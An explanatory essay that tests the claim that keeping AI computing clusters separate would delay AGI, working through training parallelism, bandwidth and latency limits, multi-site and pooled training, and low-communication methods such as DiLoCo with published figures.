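# Would keeping computing clusters separate slow the arrival of artificial general intelligence?

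## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A cluster is a group of chips connected by fast local links so that they work as one machine. Some people argue that AGI would come later if the world's AI chips sat in many separate clusters, because nobody could then train or run a very large model as a coordinated whole.

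Judging the claim takes some knowledge of how a large model uses its chips, because the chips exchange far more data in some parts of the work than in others.

### Training one model on many chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these lists, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token.

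Training repeats one step a great many times. In each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare the predictions with the real text, and compute the gradient: a list that holds, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Then they nudge every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 of these steps, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

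A single chip could not train one of the largest models in any useful time. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put Grok 4's training run, the largest when the article came out, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip of the type the article assumes, working at 30% of its peak speed, would need nearly ten thousand years to complete it. A single chip also has too little memory. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, while each of the H100 chips that trained it holds 80 GB.

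So developers divide the work. Meta's run, on up to 16,384 chips, combined the usual ways of doing it.

Data parallelism copies the whole model. Each copy, or replica, sits on its own group of chips and processes different text. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a replica occupied 128 chips for most of Meta's run, which makes 128 replicas at full size. Different text produces different gradients, so the chips have to exchange and average them before updating the parameters, a step called synchronisation. The size of the gradient is the number of parameters times the bytes per value, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), so it is about 810 GB again for Llama. At one step every 6.2 seconds, Scher and Thiergart estimate that 131 GB per second flows into each replica and as much flows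 out.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. At every layer, eight chips in one of Meta's servers each computed a part and then combined their results. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling AI hardware, reproduces Meta's choice of eight, which keeps the traffic on the fast links inside a single server.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of a model on different chips. One server computes the first few layers and passes its results to the server that holds the next few. For Llama, those results are 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 KB. During training, gradients pass back through the servers in reverse order.

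Many recent models also use expert parallelism, which places sub-networks called "experts" on different chips. Each token goes to only a few experts, so the traffic between chips changes with the text. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes the resulting mix of traffic across the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run now uses. Tensor parallelism tolerates delay the least, so engineers normally keep it on the shortest links.

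Data parallelism can work over longer distances. Google trained its PaLM model, published in 2022, on two groups of 3,072 chips each, which exchanged gradients over the slower data-centre network. *MLSYSIM* identifies this exchange as the run's main communication bottleneck.

Chips can sit idle while they synchronise, and a slow link makes the wait longer. Most of the intuition behind the separation argument comes from how large this loss can be. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a simple example. If a step takes 4 seconds of computing and 1 second of synchronisation, the chips lose 20% of their time. If synchronisation takes 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, they compute for only 6.25% of the time.

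The example describes pre-training, the long first phase. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the scores determine the next update. Kryś and colleagues write that this phase can involve a thousand passes through the model for each update, so synchronisation happens much less often. A slow link therefore delays training less when more of the training budget goes into this phase.

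### Running the finished model

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed, so there are no gradients to exchange. But each new token has to pass through the model's layers, so the chips that hold one replica of the model constantly exchange results. A replica of a large model can take dozens or low hundreds of chips, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Replicas that serve different users don't need to exchange anything with each other.

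Training requires far more data traffic between chips than inference does. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of chips needs about 10¹¹ bytes per second of outside traffic in training and about 10⁶ in inference, a factor of 100,000. They found the same factor when they measured traffic between two servers, which was about 1 GB/s during training and 10 KB/s during inference. However, the two servers had only four chips in total, so they are a poor stand-in for a production cluster.

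### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a message takes to arrive, however small it is. A lorry full of hard drives has superb bandwidth and dreadful latency. (Bandwidth figures come in bits or in bytes, and a byte is eight bits, so 400 Gb/s is 50 GB/s.)

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one rack | 3.6 TB/s per chip | microseconds or less |
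| Between servers in one cluster | 400 Gb/s per chip | microseconds |
| Between data centres, on long-distance fibre | 200 Tb/s on an existing Atlantic cable; 6 Pb/s in a design for AI training | 0.5 ms over 100 km; 24 ms over 4,800 km |
| Public internet | 10 Gb/s on a business line; 60 Mb/s upload from a home | about 100 ms on a business line |

The rack figure is NVIDIA's for its Rubin generation of chips and counts traffic in both directions. Two generations earlier, it was 900 GB/s. The server figure describes the test cluster in *DMuon-2* (2026), a paper on training methods. The other figures are based on numbers from Epoch AI, with the home connection figure coming from its later article.

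A signal in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the distance between data centres sets a minimum latency that the owner can't reduce by spending more. Bandwidth has no comparable limit, because a company that wants more can lay more fibre. Home users can't do this, and Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with ordinary data parallelism would have taken 5,000 years.

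### What "separate" can mean

Kryś and colleagues complain that policy debates conflate two different arrangements. In distributed training, as they define it, one organisation coordinates a run across physically distant pools of chips. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. Multi-site training and pooled training are plainer and less ambiguous names, because the existing terms are used inconsistently. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" for a hypothetical company network of 23 data centres.

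Companies already routinely train models across multiple sites. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. The distances are mostly unpublished, but slides by Kryś and colleagues for their paper show a Google region in Iowa and Nebraska about 100 km across. In these cases, the clusters are separate buildings with good network links and one owner.

Pooled training combines computers that belong to many owners and communicate over the public internet. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents that synchronised about every 38 minutes. Full decentralisation was still a goal in 2025, when Kryś and colleagues found no project that had managed without any central coordination.

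Strict separation goes further than either. Clusters exchange no training or inference traffic, so each can build or run only its own model. Kryś and colleagues chart training runs by the number of owners and the number of locations. Strict separation has no place on that chart because no run spans two clusters. People, published papers and ideas could still move between the owners.

Strict separation makes the strongest case for delay, but only if the clusters are also small. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. The largest single data centres held about 300,000, which was under 2% of the total but some eighteen times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Even with every cable between sites cut, the owner of such a data centre could have trained a much larger model than Llama 3.1.

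### The argument in five premises

The argument has no canonical statement, and the five premises below are a reconstruction from works that each contain a piece of it.

Scher and Thiergart discuss the closest published proposal, as a way for governments to check that nobody is secretly training a large model. Groups of 128 chips would keep their fast internal links, but each group's connection to the outside would be limited to about 1 Mb/s, which is enough for inference tokens but far too little for gradients. The aim is to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times as long. That figure applies to a single run and doesn't estimate when AGI would arrive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) states the premise behind such proposals, that "limiting interconnect bandwidth will significantly delay or degrade frontier model training", and judges that it has already been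 undermined.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the reverse of the argument, the idea that putting all Western computing power into one project would speed up AGI. If so, dividing the chips should slow it down. But that merger concerns who owns the chips, and a single project could still keep them in fifty places.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

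1. AGI needs one very large model. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, remarks that most discussions of AGI simply assume a single central system. If general ability could instead arise from many smaller agents working together, the argument would fail here, before any question about cables came up. The relevant evidence is research on whether general intelligence depends on tight connection at all.

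2. Training that model needs constant coordination among its chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls fast links essential to training frontier systems, with the qualification "based on current training techniques". A good deal hangs on that qualification. Controlled experiments in which replicas synchronise rarely show how far the techniques can change.

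3. Running the model needs integrated processing. This is true of the chips inside one replica and false of separate replicas, so the premise matters only when a model is too big for any one cluster to hold. Measurements of single models running across distant sites show what happens then.

4. Separation breaks both training and running. The "conventional wisdom", as Epoch AI puts it, is that a large training run needs its chips in one place, and its article rejects that view for multi-site training. The arithmetic of distance and bandwidth bears on this premise, and so does the record of what large companies and internet projects have actually trained. Under strict separation the premise is true by definition for any model that exceeds one cluster.

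5. Developers cannot work round the problem. In the example from Kryś and colleagues, replicas that synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step spend over 97% of their time computing, up from 6.25%, even though the link is as slow as before. DiLoCo, a family of methods in which replicas take many steps alone between exchanges, works on this principle. The open question is how much quality the model loses, which is a matter for experiments and for full-size runs. Strict separation leaves no exchange to economise on, so a developer would have to build a bigger cluster or get more out of a smaller model. How companies responded to real limits on chip links is evidence about that.

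If all five hold, AGI comes later. They don't determine how much later, so the conclusion would be true whether the delay was weeks or decades.

### Advocates who expect the opposite

Some supporters of decentralised infrastructure think it will help bring AGI about. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), written for Pluralis Research, a company that develops pooled training, makes this argument most directly. Long grants that the consensus is against the idea and sets out the sceptics' case fairly: internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre, consumer devices are small, coordination costs money, and a large enough pool may never form. Long answers that a pool could gather several orders of magnitude more computing power than any company, and so might produce the best models. Long's precedent is Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in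 2022, against roughly 240 megawatts for the 350,000 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. The comparison has to be in watts because mining involves no floating-point operations. It shows that payment can assemble a lot of hardware, but it doesn't show that the hardware could train a model. By December 2025 the largest pooled pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest centralised ones, according to Epoch AI.

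In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel describes a different design. He works on SingularityNET, a project to build a global AI network that would itself become an AGI, with a logical reasoning system at its core and its knowledge spread over many machines. The whole network should be able to do things that no stolen piece of it could. The separation argument similarly assumes that fragments are weaker than the connected whole, but Goertzel expects a network of scattered machines to provide the connection. The mathematics behind his plan is still in progress, and no working system yet shows the effect at scale.

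*Why AGI Needs Decentralized Infrastructure*, an essay by the pseudonymous sasha35625, focuses on AGI's need for data rather than computing power. It argues that AGI will need grounding in the physical world, and therefore a mesh of agents that gather data locally, adjust their own models and share the updates directly with one another. The essay offers no experimental evidence. Even if its argument is right, the clusters it describes exchange updates constantly, which strict separation would forbid.

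## What distance and bandwidth cost in theory

The technical case for delay starts with the physical limits on moving data over long distances. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in Transformer, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explains that every connection on a message's route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading the data, and longer routes have more connections. Light in fibre also travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Long links usually carry less data than short ones, and training bigger models requires sending more data, so the problem gets harder each year as models grow. Erdil concludes that the ordinary internet is too slow and unreliable for the largest training runs.

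Each of these points is correct, but the resulting delay depends on message size, link capacity, and how long the chips can do useful work without a reply.

### The time for one exchange

Suppose two sites each hold a replica of the same model and train it with data parallelism. At each synchronisation, each site sends its gradient to the other:

time for one exchange = data to send ÷ bandwidth + latency

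More sites raise the total, but at most double it. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) gives the general lower bound. If the gradient has size N, the link has bandwidth W and latency ε, and there are R participants, then

time for one exchange ≥ (2N ÷ W) × (1 − 1/R) + ε

The factor of 2 arises because the participants must first add up their gradients and then send the total back to everyone. For two sites, the bound is N ÷ W + ε, as above.

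If the chips stand idle during the exchange, training takes longer by exactly that time. But they can also carry on computing while the data travels, at the price of working for a while with slightly outdated parameters. The exchange then costs no time at all, provided that

time for one exchange ≤ steps between exchanges × computing time per step

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each exchange sends 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds over a 100 Gb/s link. If the sites are 1,000 km apart, the fibre adds 5 milliseconds, or 0.03%. The table shows the share of time the chips spend computing if each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait for every exchange to finish.

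| Link and precision | One exchange | Computing time if they exchange every step | Computing time if they exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s, 16-bit | 16 s | 38% | 98% |
| 1 Gb/s, 16-bit | 1,600 s | 0.6% | 38% |
| 1 Gb/s, 4-bit | 400 s | 2.4% | 71% |
| 10 Tb/s, 16-bit | 0.16 s | 98% | over 99.9% |

On the 100 Gb/s link, synchronising at every step makes training take 2.6 times as long, while synchronising every 100 steps adds only 1.6%. On the 1 Gb/s link, the exchange takes longer than the 1,000 seconds of computing between synchronisations, so it delays training even if the two overlap. Sending 4-bit values shortens the exchange to 400 seconds, so with overlap it adds no delay.

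Increasing bandwidth a hundredfold helps exactly as much as exchanging data a hundredth as often. A company with several data centres can do either. The 10 Tb/s in the last row is a twentieth of what one existing Atlantic cable carries. People who pool their home computers can only exchange data less often or send less of it, and they can't calculate from arithmetic alone how well the model will then learn.

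Published simulations give similar figures. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) simulates a 100-billion-parameter model with training steps of 4.9 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, the sites need 184 Gb/s to keep their chips computing half the time and 472 Gb/s to keep them computing 99% of the time. If the sites instead exchange 4-bit values every 100 steps and keep computing during the exchange, they need 0.5 and 1.4 Gb/s respectively.

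In the same simulation, the bandwidth needed grows much more slowly than the model. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 87 Gb/s to keep its chips computing half the time. A model a hundred times larger needs only about twice that, because its gradient is a hundred times larger but its steps are 49 times longer. A developer who adds enough chips to keep the steps short loses this advantage. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) isolates the effect of step length for a 5-billion-parameter model in two data centres. To keep the chips computing 90% of the time, ordinary data parallelism needs 183 Gb/s with one-second steps and 37 Gb/s with five-second steps.

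Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth than dense models to keep their processors busy. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one in twenty of its parameters on each token, but its replicas have to synchronise all 671 billion. In the simulations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, DeepSeek-V3 needs 324 Gb/s to spend half its training time computing, while Llama 3.1 405B, which does far more arithmetic per token, needs 127 Gb/s.

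### Where the 5,000 years come from

Epoch AI's 5,000-year estimate for training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections comes from the same formula. It assumes that each of the 671 billion gradient values takes 32 bits and travels up and then down a 60 Mb/s line. Each exchange therefore moves 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes 235,000 updates with one exchange each.

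The calculation leaves out computing time and latency, but neither would change it much, since a tenth of a second is negligible beside eight days. The 5,000 years result mostly from the "naive" assumption that participants synchronise at every step and in full precision. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 32 would divide the total by 8, and synchronising every 500 steps would divide it by another 500, leaving about 15 months. That plan isn't realistic either, because every participant would need room for a full replica of more than a terabyte, and the model might learn less well.

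Epoch AI also calculates that if an exchange over a home internet connection can take at most ten minutes, the model can have at most about 600 million parameters. This is a good argument against the simplest kind of pooled training, but it has little bearing on multi-site training, where the 6 Pb/s link that Epoch AI proposes would be a hundred million times faster than the home connection.

### Splitting a model between sites

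So far each site has held a whole replica. If tensor parallelism ran between sites instead, the chips would have to exchange results over the long link after each large multiplication. In a model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer, one pass forward and back requires 400 exchanges, and each has to wait for the one before it. At 5 milliseconds each over 1,000 km, they take 2 seconds even with unlimited bandwidth. A batch normally goes through the model in many smaller pieces, and each piece adds the same 2 seconds unless the chips have other work to do while they wait. With data parallelism, the 5-millisecond delay occurs once each time the replicas synchronize.

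Tensor parallelism also moves more data. By the formulas in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a 100-billion-parameter model split this way between two sites would send about 18 TB in each direction for a batch of 4 million tokens, ninety times the size of its gradient. An owner with enough money could lay the fibre to carry that much data. The delay is harder to remove. Light travels through hollow fibre, which some high-frequency traders use, at nearly its speed in a vacuum, but this cuts the delay by only about a third compared with ordinary fibre.

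Bandwidth is therefore the main constraint on data parallelism, and latency is the main constraint on tensor parallelism. If engineers keep tensor parallelism inside each building and use data parallelism between buildings, distance becomes a serious obstacle to training only when one replica is too big for one site. Each replica of Llama 3.1 405B used 128 chips, far fewer than one site can hold.

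*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with pipeline parallelism, a slow link slows larger models relatively less. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A layer multiplies this list by square tables of parameters. Doubling the width quadruples both the entries in each table and the computing it takes, but only doubles the length of the list sent to the next site. The traffic per unit of computing therefore falls by half.

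Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after the rule in physics that volume grows faster than surface area. They found that some of the larger models can train in a pipeline at full efficiency over links of only hundreds of megabits per second. In principle the law also applies to tensor parallelism, but at 500 Mb/s tensor parallelism would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide. Llama 3.1 405B's layers are 16,384 units wide. The law doesn't help data parallelism, because the gradient grows as fast as the amount of computation.

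Pipelines also leave chips idle. The last site has nothing to do until the first piece of a batch reaches it, and the first site later waits for gradients to come back. With p stages and m pieces per batch, the chips are idle for (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. Eight stages leave the chips idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can in theory eliminate this idle time by filling it with work that can wait.

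Batch size also affects which method is better between sites. Pipeline traffic grows with the batch, while the gradient stays the same size. With a batch of 4 million tokens, a Llama-sized model would send 131 GB each way across a pipeline boundary, much less than its 810 GB gradient. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, the same model would send about 2 TB each way, so data parallelism would need less traffic.

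### Limits inside a single data centre

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked more broadly how large a training run anyone could complete in three months, with the chips and methods of 2024, before moving data became the bottleneck. They built a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a model among chips, and used it to find two limits.

The first is a gradual loss of efficiency. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla scaling law, gives a model 20 training tokens per parameter. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the tokens, and the run takes four times as much computing. To finish in the same time, the developer needs four times as many chips. But if the batch size grows no larger, each step contains only twice as much work, so each chip does half as much work per step. Eventually the chips spend longer fetching and sending numbers than multiplying them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph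 estimate that on clusters of H100s this becomes serious at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where the chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. Larger runs are still possible, but they need disproportionately more chips because each chip gets less done.

The second limit is absolute. A model with N parameters that learns from 20N tokens in batches of B tokens takes 20N ÷ B steps. In each step the data pass through L layers, with two multiplications per layer, first forward and then back. That makes 4L operations in strict sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each: they measured about 4.5 microseconds as the shortest time for a multiplication on one chip, and the network adds a few more. So

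shortest training time = (20N ÷ B) × 4L × 9 microseconds

With 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, no training step can take less than 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work. The largest model that can be trained in three months then has a little over 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, because it depends on the squares of several uncertain numbers.

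This formula has no term for the distance between sites. The 9 microseconds are the delay inside chips and between neighbouring machines, so both limits on size would apply even if every chip in the world were in a single hall.

Distance lowers the absolute limit on the size of a run. If the run used data parallelism around a 4,800 km ring of sites, each step would take at least 24 milliseconds longer. The shortest possible step would be nearly eight times as long, and by the same formula the largest possible run would fall to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still about 800 times the computing used for Grok 4. Developers would probably run out of money before they reached that limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

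Under strict separation, a developer would run out of chips long before reaching either limit. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in late 2025. At that speed, the site could complete about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, an eighth of the amount at which data movement was expected to become a problem.

### What has changed since 2024

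In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the first limit in about three years. The estimate was sensitive to batch size, because both limits grow with the square of the batch size. A larger batch means fewer steps, so each step can take longer and each chip does more work between exchanges of data. In the main version of their model, batch size grows slowly, as the sixth root of the run's total computation. They called the true growth rate a crucial question that had received little attention.

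Batches can't grow forever. Averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy, but once the direction of the next update is clear, further text adds almost nothing. The turning point is the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it through the number of tokens that a model needs to reach a given quality:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

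At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found from hundreds of trained models that this batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size.

That is faster growth than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues had already found nearly the same relation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the companion article to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, calculates that this relation would raise the scale at which training loses efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a still steeper relation that DeepSeek had reported, the model gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic.

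Practice has moved in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens were about fifteen times the size used in the formula above. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, the long-standing default optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), models trained with a newer optimiser called Muon keep learning well at much larger batch sizes. The 2024 model also assumed that very fast links connect chips in groups of 8, whereas NVIDIA now sells racks of 72 chips connected this way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that linking all the chips at that speed would by itself raise the first limit to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

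Epoch AI used the newer batch-size law to design a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. The law gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. Each can take up to 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Over 6 Pb/s links, an exchange between sites takes about 220 milliseconds: 190 to send the data and most of the rest for light to travel 4,800 km. Even if computation stopped during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build.

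The weak point is the batch size. One of the runs in *Power Lines* trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's design uses 20,000 times as many tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a more direct measurement by Merrill and colleagues, in which the critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off. If it levelled off at 100 million tokens, Epoch AI's run would need 20 million updates of 0.43 seconds each, and exchanges of 220 milliseconds would make the run about 50% longer. Ten times the bandwidth would cut the added time to about 10%, more than half of it due to light's travel time.

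## Experiments on training with little communication

Exchanging data less often saves time on a slow link, but the replicas diverge while they train separately. Researchers have to train the same model with frequent and with infrequent exchanges to find out how much worse the merged model is.

Most of these experiments either study multi-site training or imitate it within a single data centre. Imitation is a fair test of the trained model's quality, because the distance between copies of the model doesn't change the results of their calculations. But training speed depends on the network links between sites, so estimating it requires either a simulation or a run over real distances.

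### How DiLoCo works

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") in 2023. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All replicas start the round with the same weights (another word for parameters).
2. Each replica takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the replicas average these differences. This is the only exchange in the round.
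4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the starting weights, and every replica adopts the result.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two formulas:

outer gradient = average over all replicas of (starting weights − that replica's weights after H steps)

new weights = OuterOpt(starting weights, outer gradient)

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. An outer optimiser that only subtracted this average would set the parameter to 0.92, the average of the two replicas' values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this produces much better models than plain averaging.

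The outer gradient is the same size as an ordinary gradient, so each exchange takes as long as it would in data parallelism. The method saves communication by making only one exchange every H steps. Despite its name, the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* points out, so the case for the method rests more on experiments than on theory.

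The general idea is decades old, and researchers had already used it in federated learning, where phones train a shared model without uploading their users' data. DiLoCo adapted it to language models by combining an AdamW-type optimiser inside each replica with momentum in the outer step. According to Epoch AI, the 2023 result showed that replicas could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500. Before the larger studies of 2025, however, comparisons of DiLoCo with ordinary training had only used models with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

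### Making each exchange cheaper

Plain DiLoCo cuts total traffic but not peak traffic, because each synchronisation sends the whole model across the link at once. The chips wait while this happens. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises each one at a different step. The chips keep computing while a fragment is sent, and apply the result a few steps later.

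A model with 100 billion parameters in 16-bit values takes 160 seconds to send over a 10 Gb/s link between two sites. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange the whole model every 24 steps, they compute for 240 seconds and then wait 160, so their chips are busy 60% of the time. If they instead send one of 24 fragments at every step, each fragment takes about 7 seconds and arrives before the step ends, so the chips never wait, even though the same amount of data crosses the link.

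Quantisation shrinks the message by rounding each number to fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, two bits can represent four, and one bit can represent two. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports tests of all three on a 2-billion-parameter model, with 16-bit exchanges as the baseline. The loss, which is the model's error when it predicts text it hasn't seen, rose by only 0.09% with four bits, but by 32% with two bits and 83% with one. With 1-bit exchanges, the model scored zero on average in tests of image understanding. Four-bit exchanges therefore look like they do almost no harm, at least at this size, but halving the bits again does serious damage unless the developer uses a better compression method. Epoch AI notes that other researchers have tried 1-bit updates but haven't yet shown that they work at scale.

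With sparsification, a replica sends only some of the values, such as the largest ones, which are presumed to matter most, or a random selection. Sending a quarter of the values cuts the message to about a quarter of its size, although the replica also has to indicate which values it is sending. Epoch AI calculates that combining this degree of sparsification with 4-bit values would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which used 8-bit values, to be trained over the same connections. Since a larger model also needs more data, the training run could use about 64 times as much computing.

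Both kinds of compression discard information, and the loss affects small updates most. Error feedback limits this loss by having each replica record the difference between what it computed and what it sent, then add that difference to its next message. Suppose a parameter needs to move by 0.3 in every round but the replica can send only whole numbers. Without error feedback, the replica sends zero each time and the parameter never moves. Error feedback lets the remainders build up until the replica sends a 1, so after ten rounds it has sent the correct total of 3, though with some delay. DeMo, an optimiser from the company Nous Research, similarly sends large updates first and lets small ones accumulate until they are worth sending.

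Developers can combine these methods. CocktailSGD used quantisation and sparsification together on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. MuLoCo combines both with DiLoCo and the Muon optimiser. Developers used SparseLoCo, a similar combination, to train Covenant-72B over the public internet. Epoch AI expects some combinations to fail because many of the techniques have not been tried at scale or together.

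### Model size and the number of replicas

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* provides the most systematic evidence on quality. A team at Google trained models with between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, which synchronised every 30 steps. Both methods used the same total amount of text. The team searched for the best learning rate and batch size in each case, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences in quality.

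The table gives the change in loss relative to data parallelism. Lower is better.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Splitting training across replicas harms larger models less, and each doubling of the number of replicas makes the loss worse. With two replicas, DiLoCo's loss falls below that of data parallelism once models reach 2.4 billion parameters. The team fitted curves to these results and used them to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. As the curves had predicted, DiLoCo again reached a lower loss than data parallelism, and it used less than a hundredth of the communication.

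DiLoCo beats data parallelism at every size even with a single replica, which involves no communication between replicas. The gain must therefore come from the outer optimiser, not from splitting a model between sites, and a developer with one enormous cluster could use that optimiser too. A fairer way to measure the effect of separation is to compare DiLoCo with one replica to DiLoCo with several. At 2.4 billion parameters, even two replicas do slightly worse than one, with a loss of 2.323 against 2.317.

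Epoch AI makes this comparison and concludes that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The losses of the largest models suggest a similar figure. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.460 with 1.3 billion parameters and 2.326 with 2.4 billion, and the larger model took about 3.4 times as much computing. At that rate of improvement, eight DiLoCo replicas would need roughly 1.4 times as much computing to match one replica, and about 1.3 times as much to match data parallelism.

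Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 replicas and gets a sixfold penalty. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the penalty is about 1.5^4.4, or 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has trained a language model in this way with anything like 10,000 replicas. The true penalty could be smaller, because it shrinks as models grow, which the calculation ignores. It could also be larger, because the replicas have to share each batch. Even DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens would give each of 10,000 replicas only about 6,300 tokens per step, or three passages of the length used in Google's study, which would make each replica's updates very noisy.

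A company with a few large data centres is much closer to the tested range. The same rule gives a factor of 1.8 for the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network. The resulting delay in months would depend on how fast computing budgets grow.

Some of the penalty seems to come from how the replicas' work is merged, which developers can change. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team found that the differences computed by separate replicas are almost at right angles to one another, so averaging shortens them. If each difference has length R, the average of M of them is about R ÷ √M long, so with 16 replicas the model moves only a quarter as far. To correct this, the team averages the directions and the lengths separately and multiplies the two, so the merged update keeps its full length.

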